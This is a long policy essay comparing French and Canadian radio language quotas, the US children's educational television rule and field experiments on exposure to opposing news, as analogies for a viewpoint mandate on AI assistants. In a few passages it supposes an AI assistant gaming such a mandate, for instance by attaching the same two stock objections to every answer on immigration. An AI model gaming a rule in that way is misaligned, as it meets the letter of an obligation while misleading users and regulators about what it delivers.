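French stations also found a way around the quota that no time window could prevent, which was to play the same few French-language songs at popular hours. A 2014 report for the culture ministry, which Provendier and Victory summarise, found that most commercial stations met most of their quota with about ten songs, and some met 75% of it that way. The deputy Hervé Féron complained that fifty songs had made up half of all plays of new French-language releases in 2013 (Féron, in *Question écrite n° 55287*).

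In 2016, the French Parliament capped how much a station's most-played songs could count toward its French-language quota. Once a station's ten most-played French-language songs exceed half of its French-language plays in a month, the excess stops counting. An amendment at the Assemblée nationale had proposed this formula. Suppose a station plays 1,000 French-language songs in a month and its top ten account for 700 of them. Only 500 of those 700 count, so the station gets credit for 800 plays. It can still play the hits as often as it likes, but it must make up the difference with other songs in French.

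The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that the heads of the big radio groups called the idea an attack on freedom of expression. One of them, Jean-Éric Valli, warned that listeners would leave for Spotify and Deezer.

The regulator reviewed the cap in November 2019. On the four large stations it studied, the number of different French-language songs on air had risen by 23% to 46%, and very heavy rotation of French songs had almost disappeared. The cap is very likely the main cause, since it directly penalised heavy rotation.

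As a side effect, stations kept playing foreign hits, which the cap does not cover, as often as before. Across all songs on the radio, the number of French-language songs in the top 100 rose from 33 in 2015 to 46 in the first half of 2019, but the number in the top ten fell from three to two, a change too small to prove much on its own. Some independent producers complained instead that the cap hurt the smallest production companies, which may have no international songs to make up for the lower exposure of their French ones.

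An AI assistant could similarly game a viewpoint mandate by attaching the same two stock objections to every answer about immigration. The obvious remedy is a cap on repetition, which would probably lead the assistant to raise more varied objections, both good and bad.

### Many songs that count as one

French-language stations in Canada used a loophole in the definition of a song. The regulations count a montage, a mix of excerpts from several recordings, as one selection however many excerpts it contains. If a station plays 100 selections, 65 in French and 35 in English, and ten of the English ones are montages of five hits each, listeners hear 65 French-language songs and 75 English-language ones, 50 of them as excerpts. The station reports 65% French-language music, but only about 46% of the songs are in French.

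In 2011 the CRTC tried to limit montages by warning stations not to give them more than 10% of the broadcast week, but that still allowed 12.6 hours. A group of station owners said montages helped them balance French and English music at levels closer to what listeners wanted. The CRTC took this as an admission that they were bypassing the quota. In 2022 it proposed to count each excerpt separately and to drop the minimum length for an excerpt, because it expected stations to switch to 59-second clips otherwise.

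Because both quotas are percentages, a station can also play less music overall and still comply. Leclerc, a Quebec broadcaster, told the CRTC that French-language music stations were adding talk to play less music. In France, the deputies Provendier and Victory saw talk replacing music at peak hours. Stations blamed the cap, but the deputies thought competition from streaming could explain it just as well.

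### Bryan Adams and the lifelong newcomer

Bryan Adams is Canadian, but his 1991 song "(Everything I Do) I Do It for You", one of the biggest hits in the world that year, did not count as Canadian. He had co-written the songs on his album *Waking Up the Neighbours* with Robert John "Mutt" Lange, a producer who was not Canadian, and had recorded much of it in England. The song therefore earned only one of the four possible points, for the artist. Yet a foreign singer's Los Angeles recording of a Canadian songwriter's work could earn two points, for music and lyrics, and help a station fill its quota.

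After a public dispute, the CRTC added an exception for Canadians who share the writing with foreigners and take at least half the credit for both music and lyrics. It left the general test unchanged, but acknowledged in 2022 that the test no longer matched how people write songs. It proposed dropping the performance point and requiring two of the remaining three. Songs met the performance point least often, and it depended on self-assessment. A Canadian would need to have written at least half of the music or lyrics, instead of all of it. SOCAN Magazine, published by the songwriters' rights society, reported that the society was still arguing for this definition in December 2025.

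The French quota for new talent does little for newcomers because nearly every artist qualifies. Until 2021, artists counted as new talent until they had two gold records, so an unsuccessful singer could keep that status for life. Two established stars could also become new talent again by recording together, which Provendier and Victory suggest may explain some unexpected duets. In December 2021 the regulator changed the threshold to 100,000 sales for each of two albums, with a formula to convert streams into sales. But 95% of the artists who sang in French on the radio in 2024 still counted as new talent under the current rules, and they accounted for 63% of French-language plays, according to CNM's *La diversité musicale en radio* (2025).

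Sometimes the definition is clear but fits a station badly. Radio Latina, which specialises in Latin music, had to add zouk, a Caribbean style often sung in French-based creole, although this went partly against its agreement with the regulator. French rock and electronic musicians often sing in English, so the language rule does little for many French artists whom parliament also wanted to help.

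Even small corrections to quota rules take time. When the regulator now called Arcom extended the period in which a song counts as a new release from six to nine months, it had to amend its agreements with about 850 radio operators. Stations adapted their playlists in January 2012, but the regulator could not measure the effect properly until November.

### What changed on air, and what listeners chose

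The quotas changed what stations broadcast. Before 1994, some French stations played 5% French-language music. By 2018, stations as a whole played 41%, one point more than the standard rule required. A total so close to the legal minimum suggests that many stations would have played less without it.

The quota does not apply at night, so the CNM's 2024 figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. On the 65 stations it tracked, songs in French made up 38% of plays between 6 a.m. and 10.30 p.m. and 30% overnight. If the overnight share is what stations would choose without a quota, the rule adds about eight percentage points. The real effect could be larger, since thirty years of quotas have shaped the stock of French songs that stations own and know, or smaller, since night-time schedules differ in other ways.

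The rule's effect on people's tastes is much harder to establish. In 2014, artists singing in French made 15 of the 20 best-selling albums in France, and the rule doesn't apply to album sales. Two decades of airplay could have built an audience for French songs, but it could equally be that the audience was always there and stations had underestimated it.

Differences between genres suggest that the quota has a modest effect. Record companies offer new releases to French broadcasters through a platform called Muzicenter. In 2024, 77% of the rap and pop on it was in French, while 79% of the dance and electronic music was in another language. The comparison is rough because dance stations have had lower quotas than general ones. Still, the law seems to have done more for genres in which artists already wanted to sing in French. Provendier and Victory say that some stations prompted French-language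 recordings that would not otherwise have existed, but their first recommendation was a proper study of how far quotas cause French songs to succeed.

In submissions to the CRTC, Canadian broadcasters put the Canadian share of music on streaming services at about 10%, less than a third of the 35% that radio must play. They took this as proof that the quota exceeds what people want. The CRTC answered that recommendation algorithms may favor some artists over others, and that nobody knows whether people use radio and streaming for the same purposes. Both points are fair and weaken the broadcasters' inference, but they do not show that listeners want the required share.

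The regulator also checked whether listeners were avoiding the quota. Between 2017 and 2019, French speakers in Montreal cut their listening to French-language stations by 2.6%, and their listening to English-language stations, which have no French quota, by 38%. So listeners did not switch from French songs to the English stations. But a separate rule limited hits to less than half of the music on those English stations, and the figures don't measure how many people moved to Spotify, which was the shift broadcasters feared.

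The CRTC took a random sample of 12 stations whose licences required 40% Canadian popular music and found that their average profit was higher than that of commercial FM stations in every year from 2015 to 2019. This does not settle how the requirement affects profits, because applicants competing for new licences often promise extra Canadian music, and they are most likely to do so in profitable markets.

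A survey for the CRTC found that the vast majority of French speakers backed the French-language requirements. In the same research, only 30% of commercial radio listeners gave stations a high mark for promoting Canadian artists (CRTC). A person can want Canadian music on air and still skip it at home. Under a viewpoint mandate, many chatbot users would probably do the same, endorsing balanced answers in a survey but skipping them in practice.

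### When the user picks

Radio stations choose which songs to play, so a quota on plays is also roughly a quota on listening. On streaming services, users mostly choose for themselves. The services told Provendier and Victory that 80% of listening came from users' personal playlists, 10% from playlists compiled by the services' editors, and 10% from automatic selections based on users' tastes. A rule on what a service promotes would therefore directly affect about a fifth of listening.

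The European Union regulates catalogues instead. Since its 2018 revision, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive has required on-demand video services to make European works at least 30% of their catalogues and to give those works prominence. The European Commission's guidelines calculate the share by number of titles, counting each season of a series as one, and exempt services with a small audience or turnover. A service can comply by commissioning popular European dramas, buying a few hundred old European films cheaply, or removing American titles until European works reach 30%.

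On French radio, a category's share of titles can differ widely from its share of listening. The 65 stations played about 142,000 different songs in 2024, and the 10,000 most popular made up 89% of all plays. A rule that 30% of titles must be of some kind could be met entirely from the other 132,000, which made up the remaining 11%. A category's share of listening can also be higher than its share of titles. Songs in French were 23% of titles, 35% of plays, and 41% of plays when the CNM weighted each one by audience size.

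That is why regulators now concentrate on prominence, or "discoverability" in Canada. In May 2026 the CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2026) set out a policy on making Canadian and Indigenous content easier to find, but it imposed no immediate obligations, according to the law firm Cassels. US opposition to such rules helped end trade talks with Canada that summer, but the CRTC said it would go ahead (Karadeglija (2026), in *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules*). In Quebec, where Bill 109 raised the prospect of quotas for French-language content online, the streaming companies' trade association objected and asked the government to build on what services already do to promote local artists (DIMA (2025)).

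Radio still has its old quotas. In September 2026, the president of Stingray Radio said that "absolutely nothing has happened" in the year since he asked the CRTC to modernise them (Cridland, 2026, *What's the CRTC even doing?*). Arcom's president, Martin Ajdari, called the French quotas "indispensable" in March 2025 (Ajdari, 2025, *Martin Ajdari, President of Arcom, opens the round-table discussion on "chanson francophone"*). In Europe, the directive requires the Commission to evaluate it by 19 December 2026, which is the next occasion to change the 30% share.

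An AI assistant works on demand, like a streaming service, but it also chooses what goes into each answer, as a radio programmer chooses what to play. A catalogue rule would require assistants to be able to argue each reasonable view when a user asks, which is steerable pluralism, but most users would never ask. A prominence rule would apply to the default answer to an ordinary question, so it would reach far more people and interfere more with what the company writes.

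### Language is easier to check than opinion

Music quotas give a regulator nearly ideal conditions for checking compliance. Two people timing a song will usually agree on whether more than half of its words are in French. The CRTC still found this test hard to automate. It considered counting words instead of seconds, and had to specify that "la la la" and similar sounds are not part of the lyrics. The test for Canadian music relies on documented facts about nationality, but the public database took almost four years to appear.

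Viewpoints have no record equivalent to the one for songs, so somebody has to decide whether "expand car-free streets, but exempt disabled drivers" is a separate position or a version of the first one, and reasonable people will disagree. A listener can also enjoy a required song without comparing it with the last one, whereas a required argument is useful only if it answers the argument next to it, which a regulator cannot establish by counting. Stations found ways round rules based on duration, dates and sales figures, and a company that had to include opposing views would have much more room to do the same.

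## Educational television hours for American children

In 1990 Congress required American television stations to serve children's educational needs, but the stations had no numerical target until 1996. Their record therefore allows a comparison of the same duty with and without a target, which the song quotas do not. Educational value is also harder to verify than a song's language, because people may well disagree about whether a cartoon is educational, just as they may about whether an answer is balanced.

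### Old cartoons, new descriptions

The *Children's Television Act of 1990* requires the FCC, when a station applies to renew its licence, to consider how far the station has served children's "educational and informational needs", including by airing programmes designed specifically for that purpose. Congress thought the market would not supply enough of these programmes. The FCC explained in *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) that advertisers pay for large audiences with money to spend, while educational programmes draw small audiences of children, further divided by age. A station that aired many of these programmes would therefore lose revenue to rivals that aired few.

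The FCC's first regulations, in 1991, counted any programme that furthered a child's positive development "in any respect" and set no minimum number of hours.

The first stations had to show compliance in 1992. The Center for Media Education, a group that lobbied for better children's television, examined the renewal applications of 58 stations in eight states. Education Week (1992) reported that many had redescribed their cartoons to bring out an educational side. The Christian Science Monitor's *`GI Joe' as Educational TV?* lists *The Jetsons*, *Super Mario Brothers* and *GI Joe* among the programmes that now qualified. According to FAIR, a media watchdog, a Tennessee station claimed that *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a space-age family, "instructs children about the world in the year 2000". This kind of gaming is relabelling, in which the provider changes the description of the content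 but not the content itself.

The lobby group had an incentive to pick the silliest examples, but Kunkel and Canepa, in *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming*, also judged many programmes to be of questionable educational value after studying 48 stations that applied for licence renewal in the same year. The stations claimed an average of about three and a half hours a week of programmes specifically designed to educate children, more than the three hours the FCC asked for four years later. An hourly quota applied to those claims would have caught only the stations that claimed the fewest hours.

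The broadcasters' trade association argued that stations were unsure what qualified as educational, according to Education Week (1993). This argument served the association's interests, but the FCC eventually agreed that some of the confusion was real.

### Three hours, and what counts towards them

In 1993 the FCC suggested a guideline of one hour of educational television during the week and one at the weekend. Broadcasters objected that Congress had rejected quotas, and the commissioners argued about it for three years. President Clinton, industry executives and campaigners agreed on three hours a week at a White House meeting in July 1996, and the FCC adopted that figure 4–0 ten days later (Kidscreen, *FCC agrees to three-hour rule*, 1996). Commissioner Quello (1996), who voted for the rule, thought three hours reasonable but feared it would set a precedent for further intrusions on free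 speech.

The three hours are technically a guideline. FCC staff can approve the children's part of a station's renewal application if the station averages three hours a week, or if it falls a little short and makes up the difference with specials and short items. Any other station has to justify itself to the full commission, which can delay its licence renewal. Most stations therefore air at least three hours, according to *Children's Television Act* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

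The FCC kept its loose definition of educational programming almost unchanged, but added a stricter one for "core" programming, which a programme has to meet on every point:

| Condition for core programming | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Educating or informing children is a "significant purpose" | A judgement about the content |
| Airs between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. | A clock |
| Lasts at least 30 minutes | A clock |
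| Airs every week on a regular schedule | The schedule |
| Carries an on-air label as educational | A recording |
| Has a written objective and target age group | The station's report |

Only the first condition concerns education itself, and the FCC would ordinarily accept a broadcaster's good-faith judgement that a programme met it. Parents and local groups could object, and the FCC would review a programme itself only as a last resort. It also declined to make stations consult education experts. It was cautious mainly because of free speech. The FCC stressed that the test would not consider a programme's topic or viewpoint, an assurance that a regulator enforcing a viewpoint mandate could not give.

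The 7 a.m. start rule shows how a measurable requirement can help programmes reach more children. About a fifth of educational programmes had aired before seven, much as French and Canadian radio stations once played their required songs when few people were listening. On weekdays, 1.3 million American children were watching television at 6 a.m. and 5.1 million at 7 a.m., so moving a programme from six to seven could roughly quadruple its potential audience.

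### More hours, much the same quality

The FCC's *Staff Reports on Children's Educational Television* found that commercial stations were meeting the guideline, based on a sample of 130 stations from 1997 to 1999. In *The Three-Hour Rule*, a study for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Schmitt (1999) found that all ten commercial stations in Philadelphia aired at least three hours and six aired more.

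In eight television markets that GAO followed from 1998 to 2010, combined weekly hours of core programming rose from 264 to 980. The number of channels also rose, from 68 to 159, because digital broadcasting lets one station run several channels and the FCC had extended the guideline to the extra ones. Average hours per channel rose from just under four to just over six, but a few stations with unusually long hours account for much of that increase. One station in Charleston, South Carolina, aired more than 82 hours a week, over three-quarters of the total in its market. But in 2008, 59% of stations aired only the minimum, according to Next TV's *1 in 8 Kids Shows Meet Educational Bar*.

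Schmitt's team also graded the 44 programmes that Philadelphia stations had listed. Seven coders watched three episodes of each and judged whether the lesson was clear, whether it ran through the whole programme, whether it would involve children of the target age, and whether children could apply it to their own lives. They then gave an overall judgement. In 2008 Children Now, an advocacy group, published a similar study by Kunkel and two colleagues, who scored each of 90 episodes out of 12.

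| Season | Sample | Highly educational | Moderately | Minimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | 132 episodes, Philadelphia | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 2007–08 | 90 episodes, several markets | 13% | 63% | 23% |

Children Now put the share given the top grade at 29% for 1997–98, and by its reckoning that share more than halved in ten years. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, since the later study also gave points for showing that learning brings rewards, which Schmitt had not counted. Another study that GAO cites used different criteria again and rated about 40% of children's programmes as high quality. The results depend on how researchers define good educational television.

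The three-hour rule does not seem to have reduced the share of programmes graded minimally educational, the lowest grade. They made up 22% of programmes in 1996–97, the season before the rule took effect, 26% and 21% in the next two seasons, and 23% a decade later. They took up a smaller share of airtime, because many ran only once a week. In Philadelphia they filled 4.5 of the 42.5 hours.

Some stations also continued to label entertainment as educational. When Schmitt's team found *Duck Tales*, a Disney cartoon, on a station's list of core programmes, they telephoned Disney to ask for episodes, and Disney's staff could hardly believe that anyone was airing it as education. Another station listed *Super Mario Brothers*, saying it showed "the bad side of greed". Schmitt thought such claims were probably exceptions by then, and most stations had stopped inventing descriptions because their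 networks now sent them a ready-made three-hour block. But these blocks displaced some local programmes. Of 89 locally made programmes that stations had recently reported, 24 were no longer on air as core programming.

The rule did not produce only filler. Schmitt credits it with prompting some good new programmes, such as *Popular Mechanics for Kids*, and commercial stations also picked up excellent ones that had started on public television, among them *Bill Nye the Science Guy*. About one in eight of the Philadelphia programmes listed a researcher in the credits, and none of those got the lowest grade. Hiring researchers might have improved the other programmes, but producers who do so probably care more to begin with, so this does not prove that requiring it would have worked. The FCC had turned down a requirement of this sort.

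The graders did not test whether children learned anything. Half of the Philadelphia programmes taught social or emotional lessons, such as how to treat a friend. Amy Jordan, who directed Annenberg's research on children's media policy, told a university magazine that "we actually don't know the take-away value" of such programmes (On Wisconsin's *What Is Educational Television?*).

### A label that parents could not read

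The FCC had counted on parents to monitor quality by looking for the on-air label "E/I" (educational and informational), steering their children towards those programmes and complaining about the bad ones.

In 1999 only one parent in seven knew what the symbol marking educational programmes meant. A decade later, GAO showed it to 90 parents in ten focus groups. Forty-four thought they recognised it, and two knew its meaning. Cable and satellite companies generally did not identify educational programmes in their on-screen guides, and station staff reported that the public rarely asked to see the files listing them.

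Once GAO's interviewers explained the law, parents in most groups wanted a panel of experts and others to approve core programmes, and some assumed that such a system already existed. Parents in all ten groups thought the television industry should have little or no part in deciding, because of the conflict of interest. Some station employees gave support to this concern, telling GAO that programme quality was not a high priority in choosing what to air and that they worried more about meeting the minimum. Users who saw a "balanced" badge on an AI answer might similarly assume that outside reviewers had approved it, when the company had applied the label itself.

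There is little evidence on whether children watched the educational programs. In most of GAO's focus groups, parents said their children did not watch commercial broadcast television at all. But the groups included only 90 parents, who were not a nationally representative sample, and 92% of them paid for cable or satellite, slightly above the national rate.

### The telenovela that cost $24 million

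The strongest enforcement began in August 2005, when the United Church of Christ asked the FCC to refuse a new licence to a Cleveland station owned by Univision, the Spanish-language broadcaster (FCC (2007)). The church had also led the challenge to the segregationist station WLBT. The Cleveland station had counted *Cómplices al Rescate*, a serial drama about 11-year-old twin girls, towards its three-hour educational requirement. The church's lawyer argued that the makers had aimed the show at adults, and the church's expert called any educational content "at best" incidental (Education Week's *Federal File* (2007)).

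In March 2007 Univision agreed to pay $24 million and accept two years of conditions. The settlement covered 24 stations over 116 weeks, or about $8,600 per station per week, according to Next TV's *Univision Agrees To Pay $24M To Settle Kids TV Complaint*. By comparison, all the FCC's penalties for children's television in the 1996 and 2004 rounds of licence renewals totalled almost $3 million for about 7,000 violations. More than three-quarters of those violations involved too many minutes of advertising, which an official can check by timing the advertisements.

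Complaints put pressure on Univision because investors were waiting to buy the company, and its licences could not change hands while complaints were pending. Stations that were not for sale could wait for a decision. In 2011 GAO noted that a 2004 petition against a Washington-area station was still undecided. The petition concerned a programme that the petitioners' expert said had "no palpable message".

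Broadcast Law Blog's *FCC Renews Television Station Licenses After Challenges* (2015) reports that the FCC eventually renewed a group of licences challenged on similar grounds, but warned that its staff would not automatically accept a station's word about a programme's purpose. The blog advised stations to be cautious and choose shows with obvious educational goals. The law may have been meant to encourage such caution in children's programmes, but the same caution in an AI assistant's political answers would be a chilling effect.

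Officials still find it easier to punish violations they can time. On 30 November 2026 the FCC closed a case against Entravision, another owner of Spanish-language stations. The FCC said one station had run 15 minutes and 45 seconds of advertising an hour during *Pokémon*, where the limit is 12 minutes, and another had shown a link to a commercial website during *Pocoyo*. Butts (2026), in *Entravision Settles with FCC Over Kidvid Violations*, dates the broadcasts to between 2016 and January 2018. Although the advertising could be timed, the case took more than eight years to finish.

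### The 2019 rules

On 10 July 2019 the FCC loosened the rules by three votes to two. It kept the total, now expressed as 156 hours a year, but only 26 hours a quarter have to come from regular weekly programmes, so a station can fill up to a third of its total in other ways. Stations no longer have to show any educational programmes on their extra digital channels (Wiley, *Most FCC KidVid Rule Changes Become Effective on September 16, 2019*, 2019). Those channels had supplied much of the growth that GAO measured, so the cut was larger than the unchanged total suggests.

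The case for the change was that children were watching much less live broadcast television and more Netflix, Hulu and YouTube, as the FCC's own analysis showed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Makes Significant Changes to Children's Programming Rules* (2019). This argument is serious because a duty on one kind of provider becomes less effective as the audience moves to providers without it. A viewpoint mandate that covered only the biggest AI assistants would be vulnerable to the same problem.

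Children had plenty of video to watch online, but their move there did not show that they were finding educational programmes. Broadcasters had made a similar argument in 1996, when they asked the FCC to count what cable offered. The FCC refused because more than a third of children lived in homes without cable. In 2019 it still accepted that children from low-income and minority households might rely mainly on broadcast television, and it kept the 156 hours partly for their sake. Yet it also let stations count programmes from 6 a.m. again, which it had ruled out in 1996 because so few children were watching at that hour.

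## Experiments that exposed people to the other side's news

Researchers know little about how many American children watched the programmes aired under the three-hour rule, and the evidence on balance rules has the same gap. A regulator can record what a station broadcasts, but the success of a viewpoint mandate also depends on whether people take in the opposing views they hear. Political scientists and economists have tested this with field experiments, which randomly assign some people to see opposing news in their daily lives and compare them with similar people who carry on as usual.

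### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman of Berkeley and Joshua Kalla of Yale ran the best-known of these experiments in September 2020, two months before a presidential election. To find viewers who would be hard to persuade, they used data from internet-connected televisions to identify people who watched a lot of Fox News, the conservative cable channel, and hardly any CNN, its more liberal rival. The thresholds were at least 500 minutes of Fox a month and less than 30 minutes of CNN, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR 2022). The 763 participants said they watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. Their average age was 54, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction.

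Broockman and Kalla described their method to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview for the research network EGAP. Participants chose up to seven prime-time hours a week when they would be willing to watch CNN for money. The researchers then drew lots, offering 304 people $15 an hour to watch CNN in those slots for four weeks and the others nothing. To get the money, viewers had to pass surprise quizzes on what CNN had shown, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that they watched 5.8 hours a week, which works out at roughly $350 each for the four weeks.

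CNN spent about 21,000 words that month on President Trump's failures to protect the country from Covid-19, and Fox about 2,000. Fox concentrated instead on race and the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that a channel leaves out facts that hurt its own side. They also found it on CNN, which gave little time to the agreements Trump had helped to broker between Israel and two Gulf states.

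The researchers surveyed everyone three days after the payments stopped. The paid viewers supported voting by mail more strongly and were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", where people score how warmly they feel towards someone. Their views on policing, climate change and race barely moved, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted.

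They also became more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. The shift was 0.20 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread of answers between people. This modest change is probably the one that matters most for epistemic autonomy, because these viewers had learned something about what their usual source leaves out.

The effects did not last. Two months later, most participants had gone back to watching Fox, and their opinions had reverted. They had accepted facts from CNN despite distrusting it, but they never came to like it more and did not want to keep watching it.

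The experiment is a limited guide to balance rules because it replaced one slanted channel with another. The researchers did not ask anyone to stop watching Fox, but viewers who watched more CNN also watched less Fox, so the change could have come from hearing the other side or from hearing less of their own. A viewpoint mandate would mainly add the other side. Some participants may also have recorded Fox to watch later. The results apply only to people who would watch a rival channel for money. Broockman and Kalla studied Republicans because a Republican was president, and said they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been president.

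The article appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of it, points out that the findings go against a simple version of motivated reasoning, the theory that people mentally argue against unwelcome information and become more convinced of what they already thought.

### Republicans who followed a liberal Twitter account

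The best field evidence for that theory comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017 they asked 1,652 Republicans and Democrats who regularly used Twitter for their views on ten policy statements. A week later they offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. Each account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the side opposite the participant's. Participants could earn up to $18 more in weekly quizzes about the messages and an animal picture that the account posted twice a day and deleted before the quiz.

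Republicans who were offered a liberal account moved 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale. Democrats who were offered a conservative account moved slightly to the left, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

The same article estimates a much larger shift of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly, and news reports could easily pick up that figure. It rests on 53 people. It also comes largely from assigning the entire 0.12-point average to the people who complied fully, so a stricter definition of compliance produces a larger estimate. It is therefore not separate evidence that reading more opposing messages makes people more extreme.

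Bail and colleagues could not tell why Republicans' views had moved. The accounts might have annoyed people simply by showing them more politics, or some Republicans might have reacted to seeing more messages written by women and members of ethnic minorities. The messages also came mostly from prominent political figures, who hold more extreme views than ordinary voters.

### Adding opposing news to a feed

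For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2020), Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in early 2018. At the end of a survey, he invited some of them to follow as many as four conservative news outlets and others to follow as many as four liberal ones, without paying them to accept. About half of those invited followed at least one outlet, and Facebook's software then selected which posts they saw.

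In Levy's experiment, people clicked through to the new outlets even when the outlets' politics differed from their own. About two months later, people who had been offered outlets from the other side were slightly less hostile to the opposing party than those who had been offered outlets from their own side. The gap between their feelings about the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller on a scale of 0 to 100. The same gap grew by between 4 and 11 degrees in the United States from 1996 to 2016. The experiment found no change in political opinions, and the final survey, with 17,635 respondents, was large enough to detect even a small shift.

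Experiments that researchers ran with Meta, Facebook's owner, during the 2020 election found even smaller effects. In one, Facebook cut the share of content that users saw from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French-language study of how people respond to fake news. Users saw slightly less incivility and less false news, but their feelings about the parties did not change. However, removing like-minded posts is a weak test of the effect of seeing opposing ones, since neutral posts can take their place.

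Two recent experiments used browser extensions to rearrange what people saw without the platforms' involvement. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), changed the feeds of X users for ten days. In one version, with 727 people, the extension cut exposure to posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms by 91%. This reduced the users' own hostility by about 2 degrees. These users saw less abuse of the other side but did not hear more from it.

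*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested five ways of reordering feeds on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 election. The version closest to a viewpoint mandate inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, matched to topics the user cared about, up to 15% of the feed. It lowered an index of hostility between the parties by a tiny 0.044 standard deviations, though across all five versions the gap in feelings shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years.

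The news version was meant to increase people's knowledge of the news, but it had no significant effect on that knowledge. This makes it harder to defend a mandate on grounds of autonomy. Most of these researchers measured how much people dislike the other party, and a person can dislike it less without understanding its arguments any better.

### Seven months of the other side in Türkiye

Most of the research is American, but Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, worked in Türkiye, where the ruling party, the AKP, dominates the mainstream media. They randomly assigned 4,720 people to one of four news outlets or a control group, and for most participants the outlet came from the opposing camp. For seven months, those assigned an outlet followed it on social media, received its main headlines in an app each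 week, and could win rewards in monthly quizzes on its stories.

Government supporters who followed critical outlets became 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for the AKP, and opponents who followed pro-government outlets became 5 points more likely to. Unlike the Fox viewers, participants were still reading more of the other side's news a year after the rewards ended.

However, only the pro-government outlets had effects on party attitudes that lasted a year, and those effects favored the government. The pro-government outlets had more money and covered a wider range of subjects, and participants found them more varied and entertaining than they had expected. The critical outlets focused on contested issues where people's minds were harder to change. Following pro-government news also lowered support for democratic principles among people with weaker loyalties.

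Equal exposure did not produce equal influence, because one side had the better product. An AI assistant would write both sides itself, which would remove the difference in budgets but let the company that makes it control how good each side sounds.

The effects changed over time, so shorter studies can mislead. After four months, opponents of the government who followed its friendly outlets had become somewhat more hostile to the AKP, but by seven months this had reversed. Hostility between the two camps had fallen at four months, but that drop had also disappeared by seven. Bail and colleagues stopped after one month. A longer study might have found that the Republicans' irritation wore off, although that is a guess based on a very different country.

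### Why the results differ

| Participants | What they saw | Length | Inducement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox viewers, US, 2020 | CNN, about 6 hours a week | 4 weeks | $15 an hour | New beliefs about events, gone two months later |
| Twitter users, US, 2017 | 24 messages a day from the other side | 1 month | $11, and up to $18 for quizzes | Republicans slightly more conservative |
| Facebook users, US, 2018 | Posts from outlets they agreed to follow | 2 months | None | Slightly less hostility, same opinions |
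| Social media users, US, 2024–25 | Varied news, up to 15% of the feed | Under 6 months | None needed, as software added the posts | Slightly less hostility, no more knowledge |
| News readers, Türkiye, 2021–22 | An outlet from the other camp | 7 months | Rewards for quizzes | Warmer views of that camp |

Only the Twitter accounts pushed people away from the side they were hearing, most likely because of who the messages came from. A loyal Republican will read an opposing senator's message as part of a political contest. The other experiments used news organisations. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, argue that people's contempt for the other side's news outlets rests partly on inaccurate stereotypes of outlets they rarely see, so contact can improve their opinion. This fits the Turkish participants, who came to trust their assigned outlets more, but not the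 Fox viewers, who thought no better of CNN after a month.

Format probably matters as well. An hour of television news can give viewers facts they have not heard before, and Broockman and Kalla think those facts produced most of the effect. A 280-character message mostly has room for a position. If they are right, an assistant that lists three views on car-free streets in a sentence each will have much less effect than one that explains what happened to disabled residents in cities that tried it.

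The amount of exposure predicts the effect on attitudes less reliably than one might expect. The Fox viewers watched about 23 hours of CNN. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment during the 2024 campaign that exposed people to roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months. The standardized effects on their political attitudes were slightly larger than those of CNN, though for one group only a fifth of the videos were political. Perhaps people are less wary of someone who usually talks about other things. If so, slant in a friendly chatbot is more worrying than slant on a cable channel.

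Payment got people in these studies to look at the news, and paid quizzes got them to concentrate on it. The Fox viewers, who had a financial reason to remember what CNN reported, learned a good deal. Stray and colleagues put news into people's feeds without giving them such a reason, and knowledge did not rise. A government that required AI assistants to present several viewpoints would not pay people $15 an hour to read them, so the results without payment are the better forecast of what a mandate would do.

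### When viewers can leave

None of these experiments tested a legal mandate. The researchers changed what a few thousand volunteers saw while broadcasters and platforms operated as usual, so no provider had a motive to game a rule or drop a difficult subject. A law would also apply to people who never volunteered, and they could switch to other sources.

In *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Markus Prior argues that when American households had only a few channels, all showing the news at the same time, people who just wanted to watch television saw the news as well. Once cable gave them other options, viewers who liked news watched more of it, those who preferred entertainment largely stopped watching it, and the two groups grew further apart in how much they knew about politics and how often they voted. The old duties on broadcasters had depended on viewers having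 nothing else to watch.

Prior's viewers were avoiding politics in general, whereas somebody who asks a chatbot about car-free streets has already chosen the subject and might avoid one side of it. Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson came closer to that situation in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013). In their experiments, some people had to watch a partisan political programme, while others had a remote control and could switch to something else, including entertainment. Partisan programmes had weaker effects on the people who could switch. *Fox News Exposure* (2026), a study of the channel's reach, notes that effects on political attitudes sometimes disappear once an experiment accounts for what people prefer to watch. Studies that force exposure, or pay for it, are therefore likely to overstate what a rule would achieve.

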